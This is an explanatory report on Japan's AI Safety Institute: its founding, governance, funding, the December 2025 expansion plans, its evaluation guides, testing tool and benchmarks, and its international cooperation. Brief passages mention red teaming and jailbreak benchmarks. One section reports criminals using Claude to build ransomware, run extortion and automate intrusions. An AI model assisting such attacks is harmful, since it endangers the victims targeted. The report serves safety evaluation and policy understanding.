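# Japan's 2025 plans to expand its AI Safety Institute

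## What the Japan AI Safety Institute is

In December 2025 the Japanese government decided to double the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which then had about 30 people. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also set a goal of 200, the size of the equivalent British institute.

An AI safety institute is a public body that develops ways to assess whether an AI system is safe and, in some countries, does the testing itself. The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published by Japan's institute (J-AISI, or Japan AISI), defines AI safety broadly to include fairness, privacy, protection against attacks, and enough openness for others to verify how a system works. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic harm. J-AISI's field therefore includes hiring tools that discriminate as well as models that help with cyberattacks.

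The institute's basic activity is evaluation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do and how it goes wrong. For example, J-AISI has published a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system gives out harmful information. NEC and other companies developed the tool under contract, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers could compare two chatbots by asking both the same 500 questions about medicines and counting the dangerous answers, then repeat the test when a new version comes out.

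Red teaming is less scripted, with testers acting as attackers and looking for anything that breaks the system. In November 2024, J-AISI took part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore that focused on different languages and cultures. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), teams from the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto, among others, tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

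### How it came about

In 2023, as chair of the G7, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for generative AI. G7 leaders approved the resulting framework that December. The prompt for a testing body came from Britain. On November 2, 2023, during the British-hosted AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that an existing task force would become a permanent AI safety institute. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, joined the summit online that day, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan in *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

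Six weeks later, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party argued in an urgent proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. It cited the new British and American institutes as one sign of this. On December 21, Kishida announced a Japanese institute to the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. He said that international awareness of AI safety was rising, that Britain and the United States had created research bodies, and that Japan needed its own to work with them on evaluation methods and standards, as Japan's Cabinet Office recorded in *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

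Kishida aimed for January 2024. The institute opened on February 14.

J-AISI's duties were narrower than those of the British institute. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a Cabinet Office paper on the new body's activities, described the British institute as one that would develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations, independently of commercial pressure. For J-AISI, the paper provisionally listed surveys and draft standards, the study of how to conduct safety evaluations, and liaison with foreign counterparts. The list did not include testing the most advanced models. It also omitted accrediting AI companies, which Digital Watch had reported as one of the early ideas in *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*.

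### Where it sits and who directs it

J-AISI's working staff, its secretariat, sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. The secretariat started with five teams and had six by August 2025. The newest team works with companies on practical uses of AI. In *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), Japan AISI divided the work among the teams roughly as follows.

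| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | Budget, publicity, staff development, coordination with Japanese and foreign organisations |
| Framework | An overall scheme for evaluating AI safety, and its compatibility with other countries' rules |
| Technology | Evaluation methods and test environments |
| Security | Research on attacks against AI systems, and a classification of security incidents |
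| Standards | Ways of checking whether AI conforms to a standard |
| Utilization | A working group with companies, and research on cases of AI use |

J-AISI has since replaced its six teams with three groups for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification, according to an organisation chart dated July 2026 in Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

Ten ministries and agencies took part in J-AISI when it was founded. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later, and by April 2025 the official count was twelve, with the Cabinet Secretariat's security and cybersecurity offices counted as one member. Five other organisations work with J-AISI under an August 2024 partnership agreement that covers joint research, advice and information exchange. Four of them do research: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT),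 the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and RIKEN, a large scientific research institute. The fifth is IPA, which also hosts J-AISI.

The secretariat receives policy through two committees. The Cabinet Office runs the senior one, a liaison conference of the ministries and partner bodies that sets the government's AI safety policy. Under the founding plan, the conference would meet two or three times a year. Below it, a steering committee decides on J-AISI's own projects. J-AISI's director chairs this committee, whose members are representatives of the partner bodies and division heads from the ministries. The plan was for this committee to meet monthly. J-AISI reports its plans and results to the conference. Under the founding plan, it must also consult the ministries before it takes positions with foreign counterparts,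 and promptly tell the ministries the outcome of the talks.

The liaison conference first met on February 29, 2024, for 35 minutes. The presidents of RIKEN, AIST and IPA attended, along with bureau chiefs from several ministries. Takaichi, then the minister in charge of science and technology policy, opened the meeting. She told the officials that good results would depend on their cooperation and asked them to help with staffing too, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). Nearly two years later, as prime minister, she asked for much the same thing on a larger scale.

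This arrangement gives a small staff access to a lot of expertise, but it is slow. In its first annual report, Japan AISI called itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information-management rules, and said that its many layers of governance made quick responses difficult. It repeated this almost word for word in the next year's report.

The director, Akiko Murakami, has held the post since the institute was founded, alongside an executive job in insurance. Murakami began as a researcher in natural language processing at IBM Japan, moved into software development there, and joined the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. At the first liaison conference, Murakami told officials that the Japan AISI post was an additional one and presented the combination as an advantage, citing experience of AI as a researcher, developer and user. Since 2025 Murakami has also been group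 chief data officer of the parent company, SOMPO Holdings. Japan AISI still listed the insurance posts as current in July 2026.

### What it does and what it cannot do

J-AISI says it has three roles. It supports the government with research on AI safety, evaluation methods and draft standards. It acts as a hub within Japan, collecting information on what companies and universities are doing and bringing them together. It also works with similar bodies abroad towards an international consensus, mainly through a network of national institutes.

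J-AISI is not a regulator. Kenji Hiramoto (平本), speaking as J-AISI's deputy director in the 2024 lecture *AI 規制について*, called it a behind-the-scenes organisation that gives technical support to the policy work of the Cabinet Office and other parts of government. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *Post Election Japan* that J-AISI does not issue fines or approvals. A developer can sell an AI product in Japan without J-AISI having looked at it.

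The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, an annual policy document, named J-AISI the central institution for AI safety in Japan. Its official standing rests on this designation rather than on regulatory power. The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy and runs the liaison conference, but it is not one of the ministries that supervise IPA. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that the government would have to change the law for it to supervise IPA's work on J-AISI.

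### Japan's AI Act

The institute predates the law that frames its work, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (the AI Act), which came fully into force on September 1, 2025. The law differs greatly from the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions that AI systems must meet before they reach the market. Japan's law established an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister and provides, in Article 18, for a national AI Basic Plan. Hogan Lovells summed up the approach as putting adoption first and using guidance and safety evaluation to shape behaviour, while existing laws on matters such as data protection and copyright continue to apply.

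The article that matters most for J-AISI is Article 16, which lets the government investigate AI risks that threaten people's rights and interests. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office listed technical support for these investigations among J-AISI's future tasks. Its examples of such risks were deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and discriminatory treatment in education or hiring that results from misinformation or bias in AI. J-AISI would share what it knows about the risks and countermeasures. This would bring the institute closer to enforcement than any of its founding duties, though still as an adviser.

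### Staff and money in 2025

J-AISI grew quickly at first but has stayed small. Hiramoto counted 25 or 26 people there in July 2024. It had about 30 by January 2025 and still had about 30 in March 2026.

The most exact staff count is 31, from the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan, and it includes people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), a Japan AISI presentation from January, lists 20 full-time staff, or just over 30 people including shared posts within IPA. Many of the staff were on temporary postings from their ministry or company, but only three of the twelve ministries that formally take part had sent anyone.

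The Cabinet Office gave a single figure for J-AISI's budget, 380 million yen, or about 2.5 million dollars at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. The money came from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which was voted during the year on top of the regular budget and does not renew automatically. J-AISI received under 3 percent of a 14.01 billion yen package of seven projects on the safety of generative AI, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発と Society 5.0 との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). The largest project, on testing a Japanese language model for medicine, received 5.25 billion yen. Another 1.5 billion yen went to research on evaluation techniques, which is close to J-AISI's subject, but METI ran that project through a different agency.

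The 380 million yen covered 15 months of work, from January 2025 to March 2026, so it was not an annual budget. The money passed from the Cabinet Office to METI and then to IPA as part of the operating grant, through which the state funds a public agency. In *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025), METI planned to spend it on international liaison, surveys of AI safety work at home and abroad, and the drafting of evaluation methods. Outside companies would do part of the work under contract. The plan included no testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

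J-AISI must have had other money too, because it had been open for almost a year before this project began and had about 25 staff by its first summer. The most likely source is IPA's regular budget, particularly for the people who also held IPA posts, but the Cabinet Office's comparison of the Japanese, British and American institutes gives no figure for it. J-AISI's income was still not secure in April 2026, when the Cabinet Office listed stable funding for the institute, from the Cabinet Office, METI and others, as a question to examine that spring.

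## The decisions of December 2025

The government had been planning to strengthen J-AISI for three months before it gave a figure for the expansion. In September 2025, while Shigeru Ishiba was still prime minister, officials wrote a rough draft of Japan's first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*. One line proposed a "fundamental strengthening" of J-AISI, including a function for evaluating AI models. The officials were more concerned with promoting the use of AI. In the accompanying slides, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, they described not using AI as the greatest risk. The Yomiuri newspaper's report on the draft, published by Asia News Network as *Japanese government's AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025), covered AI in public offices, defence and copyright but did not mention J-AISI.

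The sums under discussion were modest too. In its request for the regular fiscal 2026 budget, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Cabinet Office sought 680 million yen for J-AISI and related bodies to help make the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code) secure. It cited as the basis for its AI spending the AI Act and the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025, which the Cabinet had adopted in June.

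The Cabinet Office's revised outline that autumn, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, widened the proposed evaluations beyond safety and put the Cabinet Office in charge of the work, alongside METI. It still gave no staff figure.

### The AI Basic Plan

The staff target was added late. An earlier full draft of the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, online by December 8, contained neither a staff target nor a comparison with Britain. On December 10 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) discussed a draft at a meeting on digital policy. On December 12 the Yomiuri reported that the draft would double J-AISI's staff from roughly 30 (*Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, Asia News Network, 2025).

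The AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes all ministers, approved the final text unchanged on December 19. The Cabinet adopted it on December 23, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

In the approved text, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the government promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff "immediately", using the British institute's size as the benchmark. According to a footnote, the British institute had more than 200 people in September 2025 and an initial budget of £100 million, or about 20 billion yen.

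The plan also expanded J-AISI's role. The institute would carry out technical evaluations of AI models, and the government would use the results to track risks and take "necessary measures", which the plan did not define. J-AISI would also become the core of a system that could assess qualities other than safety and act on security.

Formally, the doubling is firm policy, because a Cabinet decision commits the ministries and the AI Act requires this plan. But the plan contains no money for it and sets no date beyond "immediately". Members of the government's expert panel had asked for numerical targets on other matters, such as the share of citizens who use AI, and the government refused because it thought them premature. The doubling is therefore one of the few promises in the plan that anyone can check by counting. The government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being.

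### The ruling party's recommendation

On December 19 the LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 (internet services built on blockchains) issued *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an emergency recommendation devoted entirely to J-AISI. It explained how to expand the institute in much more detail than the Basic Plan did.

The party wanted the government to use Britain as its benchmark and to start by expanding J-AISI to 60 people, using the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. It wanted every ministry to second staff to J-AISI, and the ministries most involved in digital policy to send several people each. It also wanted J-AISI to be able to hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority and to pay them more than civil servants earn.

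The party also asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and for both the Cabinet Office and METI to pay the institute steady operating grants. The aim was to give the Cabinet Office, which directs AI policy, some formal control over J-AISI and to end the institute's reliance on one-off supplementary funding. The last of the five numbered demands was that Japan consider hosting an international AI summit soon.

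The party set two goals ahead of these demands. The first was for AI developers worldwide to commission J-AISI to test frontier models before announcing or releasing them. J-AISI would at first rely on other public agencies and private organisations, and later do the technical work itself. Such testing went well beyond J-AISI's founding duties, but it would still depend on developers' consent because the party did not propose to make it compulsory. The second goal was to build up J-AISI's ability to evaluate cybersecurity, including both attacks and defences that use AI.

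Party papers do not bind the government, but the Cabinet Office responded to this one in early 2026 in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. It listed the pay rules and secondments as short-term work, and stable funding and the change in the law that joint supervision would require as medium- to long-term work.

### The prime minister's goal of 200

The headquarters meeting on December 19 lasted ten minutes. According to the official minutes, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), Takaichi closed it with a series of instructions. In the second, on J-AISI, she said anxiety about AI safety was growing and told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, "aiming for" an organisation of 200 on a par with Britain's.

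The prime minister's instruction to two named ministers is significant, but she set no deadline and attached no funding to it. The institute was not the focus of the meeting, and none of the ministers whose remarks appear in the minutes mentioned it, not even Akazawa. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported the summit plan and more than 1 trillion yen for AI, but did not mention the 200 staff.

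The figures of 60 and 200 are compatible. The party and the Cabinet both wanted to double the institute's staff to 60 immediately, and Takaichi wanted it to reach 200 eventually, though she did not specify when. The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 went only as far as 100. A staff of 200 would match the size of the British institute in September 2025, but the British institute is also growing, and Japan's Cabinet Office gave the British target as 300.

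### The 8.8 billion yen

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 was the only decision that provided funding. The Cabinet Office's December budget sheet, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, gave no separate figure for J-AISI. It listed strengthening the institute as "part of" a 34.1 billion yen item, in a package with 438 billion yen for AI measures. The Cabinet Office later gave the amount for J-AISI as 8.8 billion yen in total, about 23 times the 380 million yen in the previous supplementary budget.

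The Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to use the money to develop its own evaluation tools and to become able to assess the AI used in Japan for both safety and security. Its list of purchases included:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, which J-AISI would offer to companies;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents;
- research, guidelines and work on international standards for robots that work alongside people;
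- a study on how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots in advance.

The last item is the closest the budget came to the party's main goal of a working service for pre-release evaluation. It would pay only for a study and for work towards a dedicated test facility.

The money took the same route as before, starting with a transfer to METI on January 30, 2026, but J-AISI was not the only recipient. Under METI's plan for the robotics work, the ministry pays a grant directly to AIST, the industrial research institute, which can commission universities and companies. The Cabinet Office counts this robotics research within the 8.8 billion yen but published only the total. Neither of METI's two January 2026 plans shows how much goes to AIST, to contractors or to J-AISI.

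The plans do show who does what. In METI's project plan for J-AISI, companies working under contract carry out the survey of agent security, build the testing tools, create the datasets, write the evaluation program and study certification. The main product not on the contractors' list is the guides. This sits awkwardly with the aim of an institute that develops its own tools, although a staff of 30 could hardly have spent the money in any other way. METI scheduled the work from January 2026 to March 2027, with these outputs:

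| Work | Who does it | Planned output |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | J-AISI and contractors | One guide to developing and using agents; one tool for assessing their particular risks |
| Benchmarks | J-AISI and contractors | Three published datasets; one evaluation program; a design for certifying AI systems |
| Trials with industry | J-AISI's working groups | One guideline from a working group; an update of the government's AI guidelines for business; one event with foreign institutes |
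| Robots and other advanced AI | AIST, universities and companies | Three technical reports; trials of assessment methods on four products or services; a guideline on standards for agents; a manual for companies |

The benchmarks would cover bias, false information, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They would also cover specialised fields such as health care and law. For robots, METI chose two everyday cases: a robot that takes orders and carries them to café tables, and a small vehicle that drives itself on public roads while a person monitors it remotely. The testers would assess the risk of collisions and whether the robots make people uneasy.

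### The reasons given

Takaichi gave public anxiety as the reason. In the Basic Plan the government wrote, without citing a survey, that AI's risks worried the public and that it had to dispel these worries so that people would try AI. But in slides that a Cabinet Office official presented to one of J-AISI's working groups in March 2026, about 40 percent of Japanese people who did not use generative AI said they had no need for it, and 39 percent said they did not know how to use it. Under 4 percent cited worries about leaks, security or safety. The government's explanation fits businesses better. According to the same slides, Japanese firms were more worried about the risks than American and German firms, though they also saw less benefit. Anxiety about AI may well be widespread, but on this evidence it does little to explain why individuals don't use it.

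The Cabinet Office described J-AISI's staff and budget as overwhelmingly small compared with those of the British and American institutes. This is plainly true of the comparison with Britain. The Cabinet Office counted 90 specialists among the British institute's 200 or more staff, and noted that the institute had privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power. The American comparison is weaker, because the Cabinet Office's table listed about 30 people at the US institute as of 2024, no more than J-AISI had. The US institute's advantages were its budget, about 1.5 billion yen for fiscal 2024, and its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

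For cyberattacks, the Cabinet Office relied on reports by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which had signed a cooperation agreement with J-AISI in October 2025. Its examples came from a single year:

- In March, an attacker based in Britain used Claude to make ransomware without writing code. Criminals could buy such malware for $400 to $1,200.
- In May, a Russian-speaking criminal used Anthropic's coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 targets, demanding $75,000 to $500,000.
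- In September, a group backed by the Chinese government built an attack system in which AI found weaknesses, broke in and extracted data largely by itself. People did only 10 to 20 percent of the work.

These cases all come from one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and they don't show how common such attacks are. They do show that attackers were already using commercially available models for serious crimes, which is a good reason to test what a model can be used for. Of the official reasons, this one bears most directly on preventing harm.

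The Cabinet Office also argued that Japan needed a stronger institute to lead international rule-making. The group supporting the Hiroshima AI Process had grown to 56 countries and regions. But at the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, Japan's in-person representative was a parliamentary vice-minister each time, while several other governments sent ministers or leaders to at least one of them. A larger technical staff could give Japan more to contribute to such talks, but the Cabinet Office offered no evidence that it would give Japan more influence.

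METI's argument was more commercial. It wrote that Japan was poorly prepared for advanced AI incidents whose causes are hard to find, and that this could hold back the use and development of AI. It argued that guides, tools and benchmarks would reassure companies and increase private investment. The Cabinet Office put private AI investment in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. But METI set no investment target and did not estimate how much of this gap comes from worries about safety. Its performance targets count guides, datasets and reports, so it could meet all of them without affecting investment.

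Most of these arguments value safety for what it makes possible. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper on strengthening J-AISI made this explicit by defining the institute's purpose as providing the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Murakami presented the same purpose in Japan AISI's slides that May. The paper derived three missions from it. The first two are to help good AI products spread and to make Japan's AI industry more competitive through international standards. The third, the only one that treats safety as an end in itself, is to help prevent AI from endangering people's lives and property or the security of the state.

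### The four planned functions

Takaichi had asked for a fuller Basic Plan by summer 2026. In *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて(議論のたたき台)* (2026), a draft of April 7 for discussion among ministries, the Cabinet Office made J-AISI one of six themes for the revision. It proposed combining three foreign approaches: government testing as in Britain and the United States, market rules as in the EU, and open research communities as in Singapore, Canada and South Korea. Companies and public bodies would build benchmarks together, and the government would use them to evaluate AI and make policy. J-AISI would also give technical help with drafting rules, including binding ones where necessary. The paper divided the institute's work into four functions.

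J-AISI had so far written general guides for all industries. It would now add guides and benchmarks for particular fields, such as health care, robotics, finance and education. It would also revise its existing guides to cover agents and robots. The Cabinet Office suggested writing guidelines that AI systems could read, following the example of Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a method of training a model on written principles. With AIST, J-AISI would promote Japanese proposals for international standards and study ways to test whether products meet the standards. It would also supply technical knowledge for a scheme in which an outside body certifies AI systems.

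The largest change is that J-AISI would evaluate models itself. It would build a test environment with IPA, NICT and other partners to test whether new AI could be misused with serious effects. The subjects for testing listed in the roadmap include deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical and biological weapons. J-AISI would begin with language models and go on to agents and robots. The frontier models would come from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute, so participation would remain voluntary for developers. Under the roadmap, J-AISI would build the test environment first and then carry out the evaluations, within a period that runs to fiscal 2028.

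**Gathering information on incidents.** J-AISI would collect reports of AI failures, attacks and weaknesses, including foreign cases that existing reporting channels miss. It would share them with the national cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat, the defence ministry and METI. It would focus especially on areas where a malfunction could do great damage, such as power grids and transport. For serious international incidents, the Cabinet Office envisaged a joint response by government bodies, companies that use AI, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. J-AISI would also evaluate AI in products and pass on technical information to help keep high-risk products off the market, but others would decide whether to stop a product.

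**Leading cooperation abroad.** J-AISI would share methods with the other institutes in the international network, help emerging economies build their own expertise, and contribute to the OECD's work on AI incidents and tools. It would also help lead the response to AI systems that raise international concern by evaluating them. Japan had not yet settled what position to take abroad. In the consultations before the paper, one participant worried that there was no forum for discussing this, and the Cabinet Office said it would work out a policy with the ministries.

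## What the institute had done, at home and abroad

By December 2025, J-AISI had spent most of its effort helping Japanese companies test their own AI. It had written guides and released a free testing tool. Abroad, it had taken part in joint tests with other national institutes and had just signed its first agreement with an AI developer.

### The guides

J-AISI published its two main guides in September 2024 and revised both in March 2025, as version 1.10. The guides are public and voluntary.

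Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) wrote its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) for companies that develop or provide AI systems, especially the managers who run this work and the executives responsible for it. The guide covers ten subjects: harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. For each, it describes the risks and suggests what to test. The guide concentrates on systems built around large language models and on direct harm to their users. J-AISI left most effects on wider society for later because experts in Japan and abroad were still debating how to evaluate them. The 2025 revision added test items for images, such as whether a system refuses to give personal details about someone from a photograph of their face.

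The other guide, on red teaming, covers who should attack a system, when, and how to plan the attacks and the repairs. The revised version has a worked example in which testers attack a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It includes the paperwork from the first attack scenarios to the final report. 春夏冬 (2026) pointed out in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that the example covers only text. Attacks that use images or sound therefore need separate treatment.

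The guides leave a lot of work to the reader. For example, one suggested item under harmful output is whether a system refuses to give information that could help with terrorism or other crimes. To turn this into a test, someone has to write the questions, decide what a good answer looks like and judge the answers.

NII, one of J-AISI's partner institutes, has built a dataset called AnswerCarefully, which pairs requests with model answers. One entry is a request for methods of torture, and the model answer is a refusal to answer questions about hurting people. NII classifies this entry as misuse, then as help with illegal acts, and finally as physical violence. The second version has 1,800 pairs, according to Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025). People wrote all of them, and some deal with specifically Japanese problems, such as the "ore-ore"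 scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. NII set aside 336 pairs for testing and the rest for training models.

NII put 183 questions from the first version to 12 systems, producing about 2,200 answers. Three experienced people rated each answer, and NII had answers reviewed again where the ratings disagreed. Sekine (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several Japanese models among the systems. NII also scored various open models automatically on the same questions. LLM-jp, from a Japanese research project that NII takes part in, did best among the Japanese models, but NII warned that the automatic scoring was imperfect. NII's work was under way before J-AISI published its guide. It shows what the guide's advice involves in practice, but it is not evidence that anyone had followed the guide.

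Taguchi and Ito (2025), two engineers who tried to work from the guide, credited it in *生成AIを利用するシステムの安全性評価を支援するテスト観点表の提案* with organising the subject systematically. But they found it so broad and abstract that it was difficult to derive specific tests from it, and proposed a table of their own to help. Taguchi works at Ricoh IT Solutions and Ito at Mitsubishi Electric, so they are close to the readers J-AISI had in mind.

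Japan AISI also published several more specialised documents:

| Publication | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on AI systems | March 2025 | A survey of attacks from academic papers and other publications, for red teams and security researchers |
| Data quality guidebook | December 2025 | Ways to keep data good enough for AI to learn from and use |
| Incident response book | January 2026 | A framework for limiting the damage when an AI system goes wrong |
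| Chief AI Officer guides | March 2026 | Advice for companies on creating this post, with templates, performance measures and audit procedures |

With METI, J-AISI also runs the study group that updates the government's AI guidelines for business. In July 2026 it extended its own evaluation guide to AI agents.

### The testing tool

In September 2025, J-AISI released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, the tool that NEC and other companies had built under contract. It evaluates systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots, and has an automatic part and a manual part.

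In the automatic part, the tool sends 258 questions to the system. Each question comes with a policy for the answer, and a second AI model judges whether the answer follows it. The manual part is a checklist of 92 items that a person fills in. It covers matters that questioning the system can't reveal, such as whether the company tracks where its data came from. The tool then calculates a score for each of the guide's ten subjects and charts the results.

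The tool has no pass mark, because the level of safety a system needs depends on its use. J-AISI expects companies mainly to compare scores for the same system before and after a change. Companies can add questions from their own field, and the open-source licence lets them alter the tool or build another from it. The standard version is best seen as a first check, because it has only 258 general questions for a wide range of subjects.

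In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies to discuss improvements. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks were among the members. They met six times by March 2026 and tried out the tool, but did no development work. Their criticisms, in Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026), went well beyond its features:

- Companies do not know how much testing is enough to satisfy customers, auditors or their own management.
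- Tests of a model alone miss accidents caused by the documents it searches, the software it controls or the permissions it has. Tests of the whole system can take far too much work.
- A model may answer the same question differently each time, so asking once is sometimes not enough. Different judges, human or AI, may also disagree.
- Spending on safety is hard to justify inside a company, because success means that nothing happens.

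The companies wanted public bodies to standardise methods, supply test data in Japanese and share information about attacks. The report also warned that uniform standards could make evaluations less effective. J-AISI has good reasons for not setting a pass mark, but the lack of one is part of why companies hesitate.

There is little evidence that others use the tool. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, J-AISI gave no number of downloads or users and named no product that a company changed because of a test. The task force members tried it, and J-AISI says its own industry working groups use it. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the tool in February 2026, in person or online, which shows some interest. The survey of known attacks has a clearer record of use, because the communications ministry's subcommittee on AI security adopted it as reference material.

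### Work with industry

J-AISI launched a working group in March 2025 to try out safety evaluation in particular industries. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups, on robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). Companies do most of the work, while J-AISI and the ministries contribute technical and policy knowledge. Each subgroup chose practical cases to study and reported on them twice during the year.

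The results were again mostly documents, including guides for particular fields, according to Japan AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The health care group produced a guide to AI safety in its field, and JaDHA (2026), an alliance of digital health organisations, presented it that June. JaDHA argued that Japan invests too little in putting AI to practical use. The robotics group made a video and exhibited at the International Robot Exhibition. In October 2026 J-AISI updated its plan for the working group and added education and geographical AI to the priority fields. Its concerns about AI in schools include that pupils may become emotionally dependent on it or stop thinking about how they learn.

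A separate project to build a shared Japanese benchmark began in October 2025. At a symposium that month, Satoshi Sekine, who works for both NII and J-AISI, invited others to join (Sekine, 2025, *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*). During the first months, participants worked on the design and prepared sample data. By May 2026, when nearly 500 people attended a progress meeting in person or online, the project had eight groups, which cover bias, false information, risks from conversations with AI, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks, data leaks, agents and security.

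This project matters more to the expansion than its early output suggests. Murakami's slides for the May meeting described the benchmark as the foundation of the environment in which J-AISI would itself evaluate AI, so delays to the benchmark could also delay that testing.

J-AISI's work on international standards is less visible. The main forum is an ISO and IEC joint committee that is drafting a framework for checking whether AI systems conform to standards. J-AISI staff serve as secretaries on the Japanese side, help coordinate Japan's votes and attend the international meetings. They also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards on AI; each committee met six times. For a possible certification scheme, J-AISI brought together Japanese experts and consulted standards and accreditation specialists in several European countries. As of March 2026, a first international standard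 from Japan was still a goal.

### The international network

The United States initiated the network of national institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United States chaired it in the first year, and Britain has coordinated it since November 2025. Members met in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego during 2025 and in India in February 2026.

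The network's most practical work has been its joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare results. The second exercise looked at how to test models across languages. This suits an international group because a safeguard that works in English may not work in Japanese. J-AISI posted a summary in February 2025, and Singapore's institute published the detailed report in June. It also published the report on the third exercise, and the network presented both at the Vancouver meeting in July.

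Japan carried out its part in the tests with partners. Tsukiji and colleagues (2025) presented the work at a Japanese AI conference that May in *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について*, which covered multilingual testing and cybersecurity. They came from IPA, J-AISI, NII, the University of Tokyo, the company SherLOCK and Murakami's employer, Sompo Japan. In its annual report, J-AISI described the exercises as a way to share methods and knowledge. It gave no results for Japanese, so the exercises are better evidence of Japan's participation than of what it learned about any model.

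J-AISI also used the network to promote Japan's policies. In Vancouver it held a side event for about 50 people to explain Japan's AI Act to other institutes and companies. In January 2026, it and the Cabinet Office held a two-day forum in Hiroshima for about 150 people. The American institute gave opening remarks and the British institute closed it. Participants discussed testing AI after release as well as before, and a common way to report incidents.

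The members' February 2026 statement on evaluation listed points of agreement and open questions. One point of agreement was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This is quite basic, which suggests the institutes were still far from a common method.

### A safety institute among security institutes

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members agreed to drop the words "AI Safety Institutes" from their name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. J-AISI's slides from January 2026 give a different new name, and its slides from May date the renaming to February rather than December.

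The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would focus on the most serious risks, particularly to national security and from crime, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, as the US government moved towards lighter regulation. In October Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that leading institutes were moving from hypothetical threats towards malicious use, and that cooperation in the network remained strong despite the changes in US policy (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

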